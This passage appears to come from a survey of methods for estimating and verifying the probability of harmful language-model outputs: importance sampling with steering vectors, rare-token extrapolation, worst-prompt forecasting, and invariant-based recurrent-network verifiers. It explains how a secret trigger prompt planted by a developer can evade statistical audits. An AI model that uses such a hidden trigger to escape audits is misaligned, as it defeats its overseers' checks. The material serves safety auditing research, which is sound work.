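Auditors who can accept an estimate need far fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered copy of the model, in which a vector added to the hidden activations makes harmful responses more common. To correct for the change, they count a harmful response y as p(y)/q(y), where p and q are its probabilities under the original and altered models, and a harmless response as 0. The expected value of these counts is exactly the original model's probability of a harmful response. For example, if the only harmful response has probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.5 under the altered one, about half the samples count as 0.0002 and the rest as 0, so the average is close to 0.0001.

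This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The experiments also showed that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

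An estimate can be right on average and still be far too low almost every time. Suppose the original model in the example also writes a second harmful response, with probability 0.001, which the altered model writes only once in a million samples. A thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be near 0.0001 instead of 0.0011, and the auditor can't tell from the samples that it is too low. An estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

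*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead averages over prompts, estimating how often a randomly generated prompt makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran transformers with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random prompts each, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

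Two of the methods use importance sampling and look for prompts that favour the token. Another extrapolates from the model's activations without finding any such prompt. It splits each sample's final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines the first part of every sample with the second part of every other. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

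For the four-layer model, the better importance sampling method was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 9 for the extrapolation and 14 for always guessing the same number. (These factors come from the mean squared errors of the logarithms.) All of the methods were calibrated on other rare tokens whose true probabilities were known, and an auditor of a large model would rarely have such a calibration.

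Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when harmful prompts are hard to find. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding a prompt that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the hash as random makes it easy to estimate how often a random prompt would produce it. The estimate depends on that assumption, however, and may not change at all if a developer has added one secret prompt that triggers the output.

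*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem by splitting a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. The method first estimates how often prompts reach a moderate score for the target, then how often those prompts reach a higher score, and so on. If half of the prompts pass each of 30 levels, the final probability is about 10^-9. This helps when the score rises gradually towards the rare output, but with a secret trigger it may not.

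The all-prompts guarantee concerns the worst prompt, not the average one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst prompt's probability of producing a harmful output in a large set of prompts from a small test. They measure this probability, p, for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line to −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts. When the worst prompt's p is written as a power of ten, the fitted line implies that its exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-5, the exponent has shrunk by a sixth, so the forecast is about 10^-4.2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^-3.5 for 100,000.

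Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts on several Claude models. For requests about dangerous substances, their forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, the harmful output was one particular string, whose probability they could compute in a single run, so the results are weaker evidence about the total probability of all harmful answers.

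The forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers. In the halting network where the prompt a^T makes the forbidden token almost certain, every shorter prompt gives that token exactly the same probability as in a network with no trigger, so no trend in the shorter prompts can reveal whether the trigger exists. So an estimate can help a developer compare models or decide where to look for problems, but it can't certify that no harmful prompt exists.

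### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

A proof about all prompts is still possible for some models. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a verifier sound if it never misses a violation, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a safe model.

One way to cover texts of every length is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and survives each update. Consider a recurrent network with one neuron that starts at 0 and follows the rule

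hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁/2 + b(sₜ)),

where every token's bias b is between 0 and 1. If hₜ₋₁ is between 0 and 2, then hₜ is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2. So h stays between 0 and 2 after every prompt, however long. If the forbidden token F has the score h − 12 and EOS has the score 0, then the score of F never exceeds −10, and its probability is always below 0.00005. A few lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many prompts.

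In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) automatically search for invariants that reduce a question about a recurrent network to one about a network without recurrence, which existing tools can handle. Their prototype was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

Whether a proof succeeds depends on the kind of invariant the verifier searches for. Suppose a second neuron g starts at 0 and follows the same rule as h, and the score of F is 10(h − g) − 10. The two neurons are always equal, so the score is always −10. But a verifier that tracks a separate range for each neuron can establish only that both are between 0 and 2. Those ranges allow a score as high as 10, so it returns "unknown". A verifier that also tracks linear relations between neurons can use the invariant h = g to prove the model safe.

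*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVER, a tool that encloses a recurrent network's non-linear updates between linear bounds and adjusts the bounds to suit the property to be proved. Ryou, Chen and colleagues used it to verify recurrent classifiers for images, speech and motion-sensor data, several of which earlier tools could not verify.

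Unlike these classifiers, a language model samples a token, reads it back and continues. *BEAVER* notes that existing neural network verifiers handle fixed relations between inputs and outputs, not this sampling process. The probability of a forbidden first token is a fixed function of the prompt, so an invariant can bound it, as in the example above. A bound on the probability of longer forbidden outputs would also have to account for every text the model might generate along the way.

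Better invariants will let verifiers prove more models safe, but no sound verifier can prove every safe model safe. If one could, running it alongside a search for harmful prompts would decide whether any given model is safe on all prompts, which is undecidable.
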